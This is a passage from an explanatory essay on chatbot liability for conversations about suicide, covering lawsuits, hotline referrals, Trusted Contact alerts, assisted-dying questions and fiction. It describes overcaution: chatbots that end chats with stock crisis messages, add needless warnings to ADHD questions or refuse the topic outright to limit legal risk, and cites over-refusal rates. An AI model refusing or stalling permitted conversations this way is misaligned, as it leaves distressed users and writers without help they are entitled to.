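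### Would liability make chatbots abandon people?

A developer that fears lawsuits might make its chatbot answer every mention of suicide with a stock message and end the chat, much as doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes order unneeded tests. This would most hurt people who have nobody else to talk to. Techdirt argues that distressed people will keep turning to chatbots as long as proper mental health care is scarce.

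The evidence that this is happening is mixed. The needless crisis messages in reply to questions about ADHD look defensive. But ChatGPT named hotlines less often after August 2026, when OpenAI was already facing dozens of lawsuits, and a company interested only in protecting itself would have had it name them more often. A model can also be cautious about methods without avoiding the subject of suicide. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, its models refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research, although these were single questions, not conversations with people in distress.

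How a model should respond depends much on what its developer is liable for. A developer that had to pay whenever a user died after discussing suicide would save the most money by having its model refuse to discuss it. If developers are liable only for encouraging suicide, isolating users or breaking promises of protection, their models can keep talking to at-risk users without much legal risk. The existing cases are closer to this second rule, since sympathy alone has rarely made anyone liable.

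### Adults' choices, assisted dying, fiction and research

Some adults live with suicidal thoughts for years and want to talk about them without setting off an intervention. One commenter on Techdirt's article expected that admitting to suicidal thoughts would almost certainly lead to forced psychiatric confinement. Another had learned as a child not to give parents, teachers or psychiatrists honest answers to some questions. Trusted Contact is more respectful of these adults than a compulsory alert would be, because they choose the contact and ChatGPT tells them before it notifies anyone. Alerting someone without an adult's consent is easiest to defend when a suicide attempt appears imminent.

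A chatbot should treat questions about lawful assisted dying differently. A terminally ill woman who asks whether she qualifies needs accurate information about the law and a suggestion to speak to her doctor. California's End of Life Option Act provides that a death under its procedures is not a suicide, and in *Carter* Justice Kafker distinguished end-of-life conversations from the pressure punished in that case. The chatbot should not recommend assisted dying or explain a method. If she mentions that her relatives are pushing her towards it, or if the user is instead a healthy man in a sudden crisis, the chatbot should respond as it would to any other at-risk user.

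Novelists need to be able to write about suicide and researchers to study it. Anthropic's system also shows its banner for fiction centred on suicide, which is a minor inconvenience for a writer. A chatbot can help with a truthful scene about a character's despair without including details of a method. If the character's job, family and troubles match what the user has said about their own life, the chatbot should pay more attention and can ask whether part of the story is about them.
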